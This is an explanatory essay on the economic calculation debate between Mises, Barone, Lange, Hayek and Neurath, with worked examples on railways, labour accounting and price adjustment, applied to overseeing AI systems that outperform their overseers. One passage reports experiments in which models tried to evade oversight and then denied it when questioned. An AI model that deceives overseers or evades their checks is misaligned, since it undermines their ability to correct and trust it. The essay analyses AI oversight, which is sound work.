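# What the Economic Calculation Debate Implies for Overseeing AI Systems More Capable Than Their Overseers

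## What was the economic calculation debate, and why compare it with overseeing AI?

The economic calculation debate was a dispute among economists over whether a central authority could direct a whole economy without markets for the things used in production, and still do about as well as those markets had. It began in Vienna in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that this was impossible, and ran through the 1930s and 1940s. The immediate subject was socialism, but the arguments also bear on what people can do with a process that finds better answers than they could find themselves. Some writers on artificial intelligence have returned to them for that reason.

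### Allocation and prices

Land, labor, machinery and materials are limited, and most have more than one possible use. Allocating these resources means deciding which go to which use. In this debate, a planner is a central authority that makes those decisions for an entire economy.

In his introduction to *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), a volume by Pierson, von Mises and colleagues, the younger Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished this task from engineering. He thought most people confused the two. A metallurgist who wants the most metal from a given quantity of ore has a single goal, and technical knowledge is enough to reach it. An economic problem arises when several goals compete for the same resources. Every choice then has a cost, by which economists mean the advantages the same resources would have brought in another use. In Hayek's example, a community may need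 one more doctor more than it needs one more school teacher. But if a doctor costs three times as much to train, the choice is between one doctor and three teachers, and the three teachers may be preferable.

Hayek also imagined two engineers with rival methods of producing food. One method leaves plenty of land but little labor for other purposes, while the other leaves plenty of labor but little land. Acres and hours have no common physical unit, so no physical measure can settle which method leaves more, but prices can. Suppose the first method spares ten more acres than the second, and the second spares 400 more hours of labor than the first. If an acre rents for $50 and an hour of work costs $1, the first method saves $500 of land and the second saves $400 of labor, so the first is cheaper. If the wage rises to $1.50, the second saves $600 of labor and becomes the cheaper method.

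Prices also move when circumstances change. Acemoglu (2023) repeats Hayek's example of tin. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, which gives the firms that use it a reason to use less, whether or not they know what caused the shortage. In a competitive market, each buyer or seller takes the going prices as fixed and looks after their own affairs. Their choices together produce an overall allocation, though nobody set out to solve the allocation problem for society.

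### Barone's equations

Economists describe competitive markets as tending toward a general equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. The markets have to be considered together because they are connected. A change in the price of bread affects how much households have left to spend on shoes and how much bakers will pay for flour.

In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone wrote such an equilibrium out as a system of equations, building on the work of Léon Walras and Vilfredo Pareto. A toy version needs only two products, wheat and cloth, and two resources, land and labor. People also keep some land for private use and some of their time as leisure. If every price is measured in bushels of wheat, there are seven unknowns: four quantities (wheat, cloth, private land and leisure) and three prices (the price of cloth, the rent of land and the wage).

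The equations come in three groups:

- Four describe what people want. The amounts of wheat, cloth, private land and leisure that they choose each depend on all the prices together.
- Two state physical limits. For land, the total available = land in private use + (land per bushel × bushels of wheat) + (land per yard × yards of cloth). The equation for labor has the same form.
- Two express competition, which drives the price of each product to its cost. For cloth, price per yard = (land per yard × rent) + (labor per yard × wage).

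That makes eight equations, but one of them follows from the rest, because what people spend must add up to what they earn. Seven independent equations remain for seven unknowns. Barone's full system also covered saving and the making of new equipment. With m products, n resources and n′ kinds of new equipment, it had 3m + 2n + 2n′ unknowns and as many independent equations, and Barone concluded that the whole economy was "determinate". (Strictly, a matching count does not guarantee that a solution exists, or that there is only one.)

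Barone then replaced the market with a planner. In this thought experiment, a Ministry of Production controls the land and equipment, and there is no money. People still work, spend what they earn as they please, and receive a share of the yield from the collective property. The ministry keeps a table of ratios at which goods and services count as equivalent, which it uses only for its accounts.

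Suppose a yard of cloth counts for 10 bushels of wheat, and the land and labor needed to make it count for 8. If the ministry takes that much land and labor from private use to make another yard, people gain something worth 10 and give up something worth 8, so the ministry should make more cloth. As cloth becomes plentiful and leisure scarce, the ministry has to revise its ratios, and the gap narrows. It should stop when the two figures are equal, which means the price of cloth equals its cost. The same reasoning leads the ministry to the cheapest method of making each product. Since the physical limits are also the same under any regime, Barone concluded that the planner's system of equations is "no other than that of the free competition".

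Barone showed that these conditions give a "maximum" in a narrow sense. If the ministry departs from them, some people may gain, but they could not make good the others' losses even by handing over their entire gain. This does not show that the outcome is fair. The community decides how to divide the yield of collective property, and that division affects what people demand, so the planned economy need not produce the same mix of goods as the market that preceded it. But the conditions for a maximum are the same in both, so both need something that works like prices, wages, rent and interest.

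*Enrico Barone's 'Ministry of Production'* (Bradley and Mosca, 2014) credits Barone's article with showing that an efficient planned economy was possible in theory, and adds that in recent years the article has been cited far more widely than read. Readers who know only the equivalence may miss Barone's warning near the end of his article. He thought that if methods of production were fixed, a ministry could conceivably collect everyone's demands and solve the equations on paper, though the work would be enormous. But the ministry must also find out which methods are cheapest and at what scale. Barone held that only large experiments in actual production could reveal this, and that some of them would fail. An economist could therefore accept every equation and still doubt that a planner would find the numbers that satisfy them.

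### The people and the dates

After the First World War, socialist parties took office in much of central and eastern Europe and had to say how they would organize production. In 1919 Otto Neurath, an Austrian social scientist, argued that wartime administration had shown how to plan an economy, and that planners could calculate in physical quantities without money. Mises answered with an article in the spring of 1920 and a book in 1922. The article's central claim, now known as the calculation problem, was that without market prices for producer goods (the machines, materials and land used to make other things), a planner cannot compare the costs of alternative plans.

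Both works reached English readers late. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) dates the article's translation to 1935, when it appeared in Hayek's volume alongside a translation of Barone's article. The book followed in 1936, after Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, had worked toward an English version for about a decade. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in a two-part article that began appearing in 1936, and Abba Lerner, then in London, argued on the same side. In 1945 Hayek published "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the best-known statement of what economists call the knowledge problem, which is that the facts needed to allocate resources well are scattered among many people and no single mind can gather them.

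Opinion about who won has shifted more than once. Boettke and colleagues, who write as defenders of Mises and Hayek, quote the American socialist economist Robert Heilbroner. He recalled a general feeling half a century earlier that Lange had settled the matter, but conceded in 1990 that Mises had been right. They also describe scholarship since 2010 that reopens the debate, some of it arguing that computers have changed what planners can do.

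### From markets to AI systems

Here, an optimizer is any process that searches among many options and selects those that score well by some standard. Markets, firms and AI systems are all optimizers. An overseer is the person, institution or AI system responsible for keeping an optimizer's results acceptable. The comparison between the economic calculation debate and AI oversight starts from the fact that a market reaches allocations none of its participants could have worked out, just as a capable AI system reaches plans its overseer could not have worked out.

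Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium, uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for a situation in which an AI system can anticipate how people will respond more reliably than people can anticipate the system. The paper's example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol, and professional commentators at first thought its thirty-seventh move in the second game was a mistake. The move turned out to be strong and helped AlphaGo win the game. Such an asymmetry can be temporary, and the asymmetry over this move ended once the commentators had worked out its logic.

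A second likeness is that both AI agents and markets can drift from their overseers' aims. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents are optimizers, but nobody can be sure what they are optimizing. It compares this difficulty to an incomplete contract, which cannot specify what the parties should do in every case. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, a newsletter essay, illustrates the drift in markets with the painkiller OxyContin. The manufacturer, doctors, pharmacies and consultants all had reason to supply what customers would pay for, and the result was mass addiction.

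An AI system might plan to deceive its overseers, which a market as a whole does not do, although individual firms may deceive a regulator. This difference could matter a great deal. Brunnermeier cites experiments where models tried to evade oversight and then denied it when questioned, though researchers had built the settings to provoke such behavior.

### Replacing, predicting, steering and checking

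Whether an overseer can cope with a better optimizer depends on what the overseer is trying to do. Four tasks are easy to confuse, and the example of a driver using a navigation app can illustrate all of them.

Replacing an optimizer means doing its work another way and getting results as good. For example, a driver might switch off the app and plan the trip from a paper map and the traffic news. Someone predicts an optimizer by saying beforehand what it will do, or at least what kind of result it will reach. The driver may be confident that the app will avoid the bridge at rush hour without knowing which side streets it will choose.

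Steering means changing the instructions, limits or rewards the optimizer works under while leaving the search to it, as when the driver tells the app to avoid toll roads. Checking means judging a result once it exists. For example, the driver checks that the proposed route ends at the right address and avoids any road the police have closed.

A person who can do one of these tasks may not be able to do the others. A visitor who could not have planned a route through an unfamiliar city can still rule out tolls and notice a wrong address. But the visitor cannot tell from a glance at the map whether a faster route existed, so even a successful check may cover only part of what matters.

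Mises and Lange disagreed mainly about whether a planning office could replace the market. Showing that it could not would not show that governments are unable to forecast broad economic trends, influence firms through taxes or audit their accounts. With AI, we usually assume from the start that the overseer cannot replace the system, because an overseer who could would have much less need of it. That assumption tells us little about how hard it is to predict, influence or audit the system. The economists of the 1930s did not separate their claims by task, and applying those claims to AI in this way goes beyond anything they wrote.

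### AI as planner and AI as the thing overseen

Most writing that brings AI into the debate casts it as the new planner. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a critique of this view, refers to "a growing literature" which holds that modern AI has made Hayek's objection obsolete. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, predicting that data and AI will allow people "to finally achieve a planned economy". Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) discusses a suggestion by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems might one day decide how to hand out resources to people. Among the critics, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses the calculation problem to argue against a single AI system that serves humanity's combined preferences, and Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* rejects hopes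 for AI planning more broadly.

The other use of the debate reverses the roles. The AI system takes the market's place as the optimizer, and a less capable person or institution has to oversee it. This version is much less developed. One contribution is a 2026 paper that the economist Lynne Kiesling wrote with Brennan McDavid and David Chassin and summarizes on the blog Knowledge Problem. She describes a household whose AI agent buys electricity overnight, charges the car and adjusts the heat pump. The family wakes to a charged car and a smaller bill, but wonders what exactly the agent did and why. In Kiesling's account, the agent has moved the knowledge problem into its relationship with the family rather than removing it, because people often cannot fully say what they want until they see an outcome they dislike.

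Kiesling's example concerns small transactions on a family's behalf, and Brunnermeier writes about financial markets and central banks. Brunnermeier says that asymmetric understanding "does not yet have a settled place in economic theory", and links it only loosely to existing work on contracts, robust rules and limited awareness.

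## Why did Mises think a planner without market prices could not calculate?

Mises (1920) argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a socialist planner could know exactly which goods people need most and still have no way to find the cheapest method of producing them. The society he described owns all its means of production in common but lets people trade the goods they consume. A beer drinker can swap a ration of soft drinks for more beer, and money can circulate in such trades. Mises even supposed, for the sake of argument, that everyone would work as hard as under competition.

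### The argument, premise by premise

Mises accepted that people can make some economic judgments without prices. Anyone can see that 1,000 hectoliters of wine are better than 800, and can decide whether they would rather have the wine or 500 hectoliters of oil. A farmer living alone can also choose between more pasture and more hunting, because only a few steps separate the work from the meal. But a country deciding whether to dam a river for electricity or extend a coal mine faces long chains of production with many branches. The value of a turbine or a mine shaft depends on everything it helps to make, and Mises thought no single mind could survey all the possibilities.

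Comparing the costs of such projects requires a common unit, as it did with Hayek's acres and hours. Mises thought human satisfaction could not supply one because people rank goods without measuring their value. Two loaves of bread are worth more than one, but less than twice as much.

Exchange does supply a unit, and Mises claimed three advantages for it:

- Market prices reflect the valuations of everyone who trades, although one person's satisfaction is not directly comparable with another's.
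- They act as a check on waste. Producers who cannot cover their costs at market prices learn that others have found better uses for the same materials.
- They reduce all goods to a single unit, usually money.

He also described an "intellectual division of labor" behind these prices. People rank finished goods as consumers, and as producers they put materials and equipment to whatever use they expect to bring the greatest return. Many people therefore share the work of valuing goods, and none of them needs to understand the whole economy.

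People can calculate with market prices only if they trade producer goods for money. Common ownership ends that trade. Mises anticipated the reply that a coal syndicate could charge an iron syndicate for its coal. He answered that no true price could form unless each syndicate owned its means of production, and that such a system would no longer be socialism.

The article says little about why ownership should matter so much. The economist Joseph Salerno gave a reason in a postscript to the 1990 edition. Managers who do not own what they trade will bid according to the rewards the planner sets for them. To set those rewards well, the planner would already need to know what the resources were worth.

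### Three routes for a railway

The best-known example in the article is a new railway. The planner must decide whether to build it and, if so, along which route. Mises gave no figures, but invented ones can show where the comparison stops. Suppose three routes would carry the same traffic, and that these totals cover building each line and running it over its lifetime:

| Route | Labor (hours) | Iron (tons) | Coal (tons) |
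|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 4 million | 12,000 | 90,000 |
| Tunnel | 6 million | 8,000 | 60,000 |
| Coast | 7 million | 9,000 | 70,000 |

The coast route needs more of everything than the tunnel, so the planner can reject it without any prices. Choosing between the valley and the tunnel is harder because the tunnel takes 2 million more hours of labor but saves 4,000 tons of iron and 30,000 tons of coal, and the planner can't subtract tons from hours to compare the two routes.

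In a market economy, an hour of labor might cost $1, a ton of iron $200 and a ton of coal $50. The extra labor would then cost $2 million. The savings would be $800,000 on iron and $1.5 million on coal, so the tunnel would be $300,000 cheaper.

Without prices, the planner has to work out what else the resources could have produced. The iron might go into cranes for a harbor, but the value of the cranes depends on what the harbor handles and on how much labor and coal it uses. The planner then has to work out what else that labor and coal could have produced. The same problem arises in deciding whether to build at all. If the valley line replaced horse-drawn carts and freed 5 million hours of labor and 20,000 tons of oats, the country would have more labor and oats but less iron and coal.

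Mises thought the authorities would still issue orders, but would base them on "vague estimates". Without a unit to calculate in, they also could not find out later whether they had chosen well. The success of any economic change, he wrote, could be "neither appraised in advance nor later retrospectively determined".

### The two exceptions

Mises conceded that a static economy could do without calculation. If a planner took over the final arrangements of a market economy and nothing ever changed, production could continue as before. He thought this possible only in theory, because conditions always change. Socialism itself would change them by leveling incomes, which would alter what people buy.

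Mises also conceded that state and city enterprises inside a market economy can calculate, because they use the market prices around them. They can also see which improvements have worked in similar private firms, and they buy equipment from private suppliers who keep improving it. Their success therefore does not show that they could manage if every enterprise belonged to the state.

Salerno extended this point to the Soviet Union, whose planners could copy production methods from capitalist countries. He may be right, but this makes the claim that calculation was impossible hard to test. No planned economy has covered the whole world, so a defender of the claim can attribute any success to copying.

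### Neurath's calculation in kind

Neurath, whose confidence in wartime planning had provoked Mises's article, denied that a planner needed a common unit. His book *Durch die Kriegswirtschaft zur Naturalwirtschaft* ("Through the War Economy to an Economy in Kind", 1919) called for a central economic office to compile "universal statistics" as the basis for a plan. The office would calculate in kind, which means working directly with the physical quantities in those statistics.

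The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, a supplement to its entry on Neurath, explains how Neurath expected people to choose among plans. Experts would draw up several complete plans and describe life under each, including food, housing, working hours and illness. The people's representatives would then compare the plans as wholes. Neurath likened the planner to the captain of a battleship, who weighs engine power, ammunition and food supplies without pricing any of them. Captains do make such trade-offs, but a planner has many goals rather than one main goal, and must manage an entire economy rather than a ship's supplies.

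Neurath also attacked the calculations of capitalist firms in a 1925 essay, translated in *Economic Writings* (2004). A company may return to profit while people go hungry, and the hunger will not appear in its accounts. He imagined an economy with one central bank and one central trust, which together set the prices of raw materials and finished goods. Their books could show a large profit while the economy collapsed.

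The same essay concedes that an inspector can tell that a factory could have made the same rails with less coal and labor, but that no calculation can settle whether the economy should make more rails and fewer sewing machines. The planner in the railway example faced the same limit, and could reject the coast route but not choose between the other two. Neurath and Mises agreed on where calculation in kind stops, but disagreed about whether judgment could settle the remaining choices.

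Judgment can choose among a few finished plans, but somebody has to draft them first, and each draft contains thousands of choices like the one between rails and sewing machines. The representatives might pick the best of three plans without knowing that a much better fourth was possible. According to the encyclopedia, Neurath later moved toward a weaker position, which defended calculation in kind without insisting on a moneyless economy.

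### Counting hours of labor

Other socialists accepted the need for a unit and proposed labor time. Friedrich Engels had written that society could simply calculate how many hours of labor a steam engine contained. Mises agreed that labor was the only conceivable candidate but raised two objections.

Mises objected that labor time, as a substitute for prices, leaves out the scarcity of natural resources. He imagined two products, P and Q, made with a raw material that takes one hour per unit to obtain. P needs two units of the material and eight hours of further work, while Q needs one unit and nine hours, so each counts as ten hours. But if the material is scarce, P should count for more because it uses more of it. Mises also objected that labor varies in quality. Without a market, he thought, any rate for converting skilled hours into unskilled ones would be arbitrary.

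Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, defended labor-time accounting against both objections. They count the hours worked directly on a product plus the hours contained in its inputs. Suppose a ton of coal takes 10 hours of direct labor and a tenth of a ton of iron, while a ton of iron takes 80 hours and one ton of coal. Then:

- hours in coal = 10 + (0.1 × hours in iron)
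- hours in iron = 80 + (1 × hours in coal)

The solution is 20 hours for coal and 100 for iron. In the railway example, the tunnel would save 600,000 hours' worth of coal and 400,000 hours' worth of iron but require 2 million hours. The valley is therefore clearly the better route under labor accounting, whereas the tunnel was better at market prices.

The answers differ because iron and coal cost more in that market than the labor used to produce them. If coal costs more because good seams are scarce, labor accounting omits important information, as Mises warned. But if a mining monopoly has pushed up the price, the labor figure may be the better guide.

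Cottrell and Cockshott treat training as an input to skilled work. If 4,000 hours of training support 40,000 hours of work, each hour of that work counts as 1.1 hours. Teachers are skilled too, so the planner repeats the calculation until the figures stop changing. This is a good reply to the charge that any conversion rate must be arbitrary, at least for skills that people acquire through training.

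Cottrell and Cockshott's reply on natural resources is weaker. They suggest funding research into substitutes and charging it to the industries that use the scarce material. A charge of half an hour per unit would raise P to 11 hours and Q to 10.5, putting P above Q as Mises wanted. But they concede that no simple rule determines how much research to fund, so the size of the gap depends on judgment.

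They also point out that Mises held money and labor time to different standards. He admitted that calculation in money has "serious defects", such as leaving the beauty of a waterfall out of a waterworks' accounts, yet he thought it good enough for practical life. But he rejected labor time completely after finding two defects in it, even though an imperfect unit might still be much better than none.

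### Impossible, or only without a yardstick?

Cottrell and Cockshott recount that many economists after the Second World War believed Barone's equations had answered Mises's argument twelve years before he made it. The economist Don Lavoie disagreed in 1985. He argued that Mises had never denied that socialism could work under static conditions, and that his objection was that nobody could set up the equations in a changing economy.

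A passage in the 1920 article weakens Mises's claim that a planner could not calculate. He allowed that a planner might value a resource by working out which needs would go unmet without it, but said the planner could not express this value as a money price. But his socialist society still has a market for consumer goods. If losing a ton of iron would mean losing certain quantities of bread and shoes, the planner could add up that loss at the prices people pay for them. Mises gives no reason in the article why this would fail, except that nobody trades the iron. Economists later developed the idea into shadow prices, which a planner computes from the plan itself.

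The common unit is therefore available in principle, and the hard part is tracing how each ton of iron would affect the whole economy. Salerno still insisted that Mises meant literal impossibility, partly because the equations describe an economy that has already finished adjusting, a point Mises made in his later treatise *Human Action* (1949). A real economy starts with machines and skills in the wrong places, and the planner must decide how to move them. But equations can include dates as well as quantities. This makes the problem much larger, which is a different objection from the lack of a common unit.

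Mises's 1920 argument establishes only that, without prices for producer goods or some substitute, a planner can reject plainly wasteful methods but has no basis for choosing among the rest. Whether a planner could build an adequate substitute depends on the available information and computing power, which the argument does not cover.

### Depending on someone else's measure

An overseer of an AI system could face a similar difficulty. Suppose a hospital asks a system for plans to test a new drug. One plan needs more patients, while another needs more laboratory time and an extra year. The hospital knows it wants a safe and effective drug, and it can reject any plan that is worse than another in every respect. But to choose between the remaining plans, it must know what else could be done with those patients, that laboratory time and that year. If only the AI system can estimate this, the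 hospital is judging the system's plans by the system's own figures.

People who judge a business by market prices rely on the judgments of many traders, who lose money when they are wrong. The hospital gets all its figures from the system whose plans it is judging. This is closer to Neurath's central trust, which could set the prices in its own accounts. Even if the system is honest, a mistake that spoils a plan may also spoil the estimate used to judge it.

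The hospital could instead use a measure from outside, such as the costs of earlier drug trials or estimates from independent researchers, just as city enterprises use market prices. This works as long as people outside the system still do comparable work. If AI systems took over most of that work, the old figures would become less reliable as methods changed, as old prices do after their market disappears.

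## Could Lange's planning board imitate the market by trial and error?

Mises had denied that a planner could calculate without market prices for producer goods, but Barone's equations seemed to offer a substitute for those prices. In the 1930s, critics of planning therefore began to ask whether anybody could solve the equations. Hayek, in a 1935 essay reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*, granted that a solution was logically possible. But a planner would have to treat the same good at a different place or time as a separate product, so an advanced economy would have at least hundreds of thousands of unknowns. He thought nobody could solve that many equations in a lifetime with the methods of 1935, and the planner would constantly need new solutions. Robbins had made much the same objection in *The Great Depression* (1934).

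Even a small economy requires many equations. Pareto, whom Hayek quoted in 1940, counted 70,699 for 100 people and 700 goods. Of these, 70,000 are for the amount of each good that each person ends up with, and 699 are for the prices of every good except the one used to measure the others. Pareto concluded that the only practical way to solve such a system was to observe the prices and quantities the market produced. However, the number of equations alone does not determine how much computing they would take.

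### Lange's rules

In his 1936–37 reply to Mises, republished as a book in 1938, Lange argued that the board could find the right prices without solving any equations. It could announce a price for each good, watch for shortages and surpluses, and correct the price. The idea came from the American economist Fred M. Taylor, who had suggested in 1928 that planners issue tables of provisional prices and revise any that turned out wrong.

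Lange also thought Mises had confused two meanings of "price". Usually a price is the money paid for something in a market. More broadly, it means the "terms on which alternatives are offered", and Lange believed that a list issued by a board could provide those terms if every manager took them as fixed. In *Oskar Lange and the "Competitive Solution"*, a chapter hostile to Lange, Huerta de Soto objects that managers can do arithmetic with any list of numbers, but the arithmetic is useful only if the numbers reflect real scarcities. That is true, and Lange intended the trial and error to make the board's prices reflect those scarcities.

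Lange's scheme keeps several markets. Consumers spend their incomes as they like, and markets set the prices of consumer goods. Workers choose their occupations and bargain over wages. Small private businesses survive alongside the state industries. The board sets the prices of machines, materials and other means of production. It also decides how much the country invests, and an interest rate divides the capital among industries.

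Within this framework, the board and the managers follow simple rules:

- The board raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus. It does not ration.
- Plant managers use the cheapest method at the official prices. They expand output until marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit, equals the price.
- The directors of each industry adjust its total equipment so that the industry's marginal cost is as low as possible.

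Lange's first version of the output rules instead made price equal to the lowest average cost, which Lerner (1936) criticized in *A Note on Socialist Economics*. Under perfect competition, average and marginal cost are equal, so setting price equal to either would work. But no real economy is perfectly competitive, and only marginal cost shows whether one more unit is worth making.

Suppose a ferry with plenty of empty seats costs $1,000 a day to run, plus $1 per passenger. With 200 passengers, the average cost is $6. If the fare is $6, someone who would pay $4 stays on shore, although carrying them would use only $1 of resources. Lerner would charge $1 and let the ferry run at a loss. He thought Lange had taken competitive equilibrium as the goal, when it was only a means of putting resources to their best use.

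### Do the prices settle?

Lange said in which direction the board should move a price, but not how far. The simplest way to fill the gap is to make each correction proportional to the shortage:

p(t+1) = p(t) + k(D − S)

Here p(t) is the current price, D is the quantity people want, S is the quantity producers offer, and k sets the size of the correction. Walras had described markets adjusting in a similar way and called the process tâtonnement, French for "groping".

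Suppose monthly demand for steel is D = 100 − 2p tons and supply is S = 4p − 20 tons. At a price of $20, both are 60 tons. If the board starts at $10, buyers want 80 tons and producers offer 20. With k = 0.1, the shortage of 60 tons raises the price by $6 to $16. The next two corrections bring it to $18.40 and $19.36, and each step removes 60% of the remaining error.

With k = 0.4, the same shortage sends the price to $34. There are now 84 tons too many, so the next correction takes the price down to $0.40. By the formula, each miss is 40% larger than the one before and on the other side of $20. (In reality, neither supply nor the price could fall below zero. With those limits, the price ends up jumping between $0 and $40 forever.)

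In this market a $1 rise in price shrinks the shortage by 6 tons, so the process settles only if k is below 2 ÷ 6, or one third. The board can adjust prices without knowing how anyone makes steel, but unless it has a rough idea of how strongly buyers and sellers react to prices, it must take very small steps and accept slow progress.

Small steps may not help when several markets are connected. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf constructed an economy with three goods and three people in which prices never settle. We can call the goods bread, butter and jam. Anna owns a kilo of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and butter. Ben owns a kilo of butter and wants equal amounts of butter and jam. Carla owns a kilo of jam and wants equal amounts of jam and bread. All three markets balance if the prices are equal.

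Now suppose bread costs $2 a kilo and butter and jam cost $1. Anna's bread is worth $2, and a kilo each of bread and butter costs $3, so she can afford two thirds of a kilo of each. By the same reasoning, Ben takes half a kilo each of butter and jam, and Carla takes a third of a kilo each of jam and bread. Demand for bread equals supply, but people want a sixth of a kilo more butter than there is and a sixth of a kilo less jam.

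The board therefore raises the price of butter and lowers the price of jam. This makes Ben richer and Carla poorer, which changes what they can buy and unbalances the bread market. Over time the highest price passes from bread to butter, then to jam, and back to bread. If the board changes prices in tiny steps, they circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. Larger steps move them further away.

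This economy is artificial, but in the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that standard theory cannot rule out such behavior. Even if each person's choices are consistent, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way. The main restrictions are that only relative prices matter and that people spend exactly what they earn. The board's rule could therefore send prices along almost any path, depending on who owns what and what people prefer.

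Prices are certain to converge under some special conditions, for example if a rise in one price always increases demand for every other good. Goods that people use together, like bread and butter, can violate this condition. In 1976 the mathematician Stephen Smale described a rule that works much more widely, but it uses information about how demand for each good responds to every price. With 1,000 goods, the board would need a million numbers, and Lange's scheme was appealing partly because the board would not have to collect such data.

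These results do not show how often real prices would fail to settle. They are also as much a problem for the textbook account of markets, from which Lange took his procedure, as they are for Lange. But Lange claimed that the board could start from random prices and still approach the right ones, and Scarf's example shows that this is not true in general.

Even when prices settle, the search for them wastes resources. In Walras's account, nobody trades until the right prices have been found, but Lange's factories would be producing during the search. If the board initially prices steel too low, factories use some of it to make things that were not worth making, and correcting the price later does not recover that steel.

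### Hayek's reply and the answers to it

Hayek reviewed Lange's book in 1940 together with *Economics of Socialism* (1939), in which the British economist H. D. Dickinson proposed nearly the same scheme. Hayek conceded that trial and error could approach an equilibrium if conditions stayed constant, which was too generous given Scarf's example. But he argued that conditions change every day, so what matters is how quickly prices adjust.

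In a market, a price can change as soon as a buyer and a seller learn of a reason to change it. The board would have to wait for reports, verify them, and then notify everyone who used the old price. It would also have to set prices for broad classes of goods, so a sudden shortage in one town might not affect the price.

In the steel example, longer delays between price revisions lead to larger shortages. Suppose demand grows by 6 tons every month, so that the equilibrium price rises by $1 a month. If k = 0.1 and the board revises the price monthly, the price is eventually about $1.67 too low at each revision, with a shortage of 10 tons. If the board revises it every three months, the price is eventually $5 too low at each revision, with a shortage of 30 tons.

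Lange wrote in one place that the board would adjust prices constantly, but in another that an error would show up at the end of an accounting period. Dickinson expected small adjustments to be enough except after major inventions or large changes in taste. He also wanted the board to estimate demand statistically, which would help it choose the size of each correction. Hayek thought the board would be far slower than a market, but admitted that how much slower was a matter of practical judgment.

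For some goods, the board would have no shortage to observe. Shipyards and machine builders often make a product once, for one customer, and the firms able to bid vary from order to order. To set a price, the board would have to study the estimates of every possible supplier and buyer. Hayek thought Lange and Dickinson overlooked such goods because they were thinking of perfect competition, in which many firms sell identical products.

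The instruction to use the cheapest method also works only if managers know what that method is. Hayek argued that producers have to keep discovering it, and that often an outsider finds it and undercuts established firms. If the board fixed prices, the outsider would have to convince the board before charging less.

This objection applies less to someone who already runs a plant. Under Lange's rules, a manager with a cheaper method could sell at the official price and expand output until marginal cost rose to that price. The extra output would create a surplus, and the board would lower the price. But an outsider has no plant, and in a fully socialized industry only the authorities can provide one. Lange had written that the administrators of a socialist economy would know as much about production as capitalist entrepreneurs do. Hayek accepted this as a claim about all the managers and officials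 taken together, but not as a claim that the board could use all their knowledge in its own decisions.

Lange told managers to treat prices as constant in their accounts. That is hard to do sensibly if a manager can see that the price of coal is about to rise. Buying early would save the plant money, but perhaps only because the board was slow to raise the price. Many other costs also depend on forecasts. Running a machine hard and skipping maintenance, for example, is cheap this year but may be expensive later. Wiseman (1953), in *Uncertainty, costs, and collectivist economic planning*, argued that once the future is uncertain, the marginal-cost rule in its usual form gives managers no clear guidance.

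Finally, managers have to be held responsible for their mistakes. Managers with no property of their own have little to lose, so they might gamble with public money. Dickinson proposed bonuses to prevent this. Hayek expected managers to be too cautious instead, because an official would decide after each failure whether the risk had been justified. Managers would care more about being able to defend a decision than about whether it turned out well. He also thought an ordinary audit would not be enough. Auditors could establish what a manager had spent, but to find out whether the same output could have cost less, they would have to consider everything the manager might have done.

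This may be the most serious objection, because faster communication would not remove it. It does not show that the scheme would fail, since large private companies also employ managers who do not own what they manage. But these companies can compare their costs and profits with those of independent rivals, and shareholders can sell their shares when they lose confidence.

### Lange's answer in 1967

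Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, reports that Lange promised in 1940 to write a reply that autumn but never did. In 1945, Lange abandoned a second edition of his book because his views had changed too much. Kowalik thinks the most likely explanation is that Lange was moving toward a mixed economy with a full market mechanism.

Lange's reply, "The Computer and the Market", appeared in 1967, two years after his death. He wrote that if he were rewriting his old article, he would ask Hayek and Robbins "so what's the trouble?", because an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old-fashioned computing device, slow and prone to swings. He admitted that in the 1930s he had assumed that trial and error would converge, and that the market's own adjustments might not converge either.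 He also noted that the market's adjustments shift income between groups, as those in Scarf's economy do.

Lange's essay is more moderate than Huerta de Soto's account, which describes Lange as returning to rigid central planning in his last years because computers had made competition unnecessary. He wrote that some problems might be too large for any computer, or too expensive to solve that way, and that the market could handle them. Socialist countries already distributed consumer goods through markets, and he saw no point in replacing these. A computer could forecast what people would buy, but actual sales would still have to confirm the forecast.

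For long-term investment, Lange preferred planning to both current market prices and trial and error. Current prices reflect current conditions, which a big investment changes. In his example, people want television sets only after a television industry exists. He therefore wanted planners to set a goal, such as the fastest growth in national income, and compute future shadow prices from the plan.

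The essay answers the objection about solving the equations, but it gives up an advantage of the 1930s scheme, in which a board using trial and error needed only to see shortages and surpluses. A computer needs the equations themselves, with figures for what people want and what each method of production requires. Dickinson had dropped his own proposal to solve the equations because of a related problem, having come to see that the data would keep changing. He still thought that two or three thousand equations would be enough and that somebody could solve them.

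### What the board can see

Lange's scheme is a form of oversight in which the board guides managers without doing their work. The board reacts to the gap between what people want and what producers offer, which it can do without understanding how anything is made. If a mine floods or an engineer finds a better way to make steel, the board only needs to notice the resulting shortage or surplus.

But a market can balance even when producers are wasteful. Suppose steelmakers become careless with coal, so that supply falls from 4p − 20 to 4p − 40. The board sees a shortage and raises the price until the market balances, at about $23.33 and 53 tons. Buyers pay more for less steel, but the board sees neither a shortage nor a surplus, just as at $20. Unless it investigates costs, it relies on managers to follow the rules and report honestly.

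An overseer could use the same method on an AI system. Suppose a hospital lets a system schedule its surgeries and wants its nurses' overtime to total no more than 100 hours a week. The system's objective could include a penalty for overtime, which the hospital raises after a week above the limit and lowers after a week below it. Nobody at the hospital would need to understand how the system builds the schedule.

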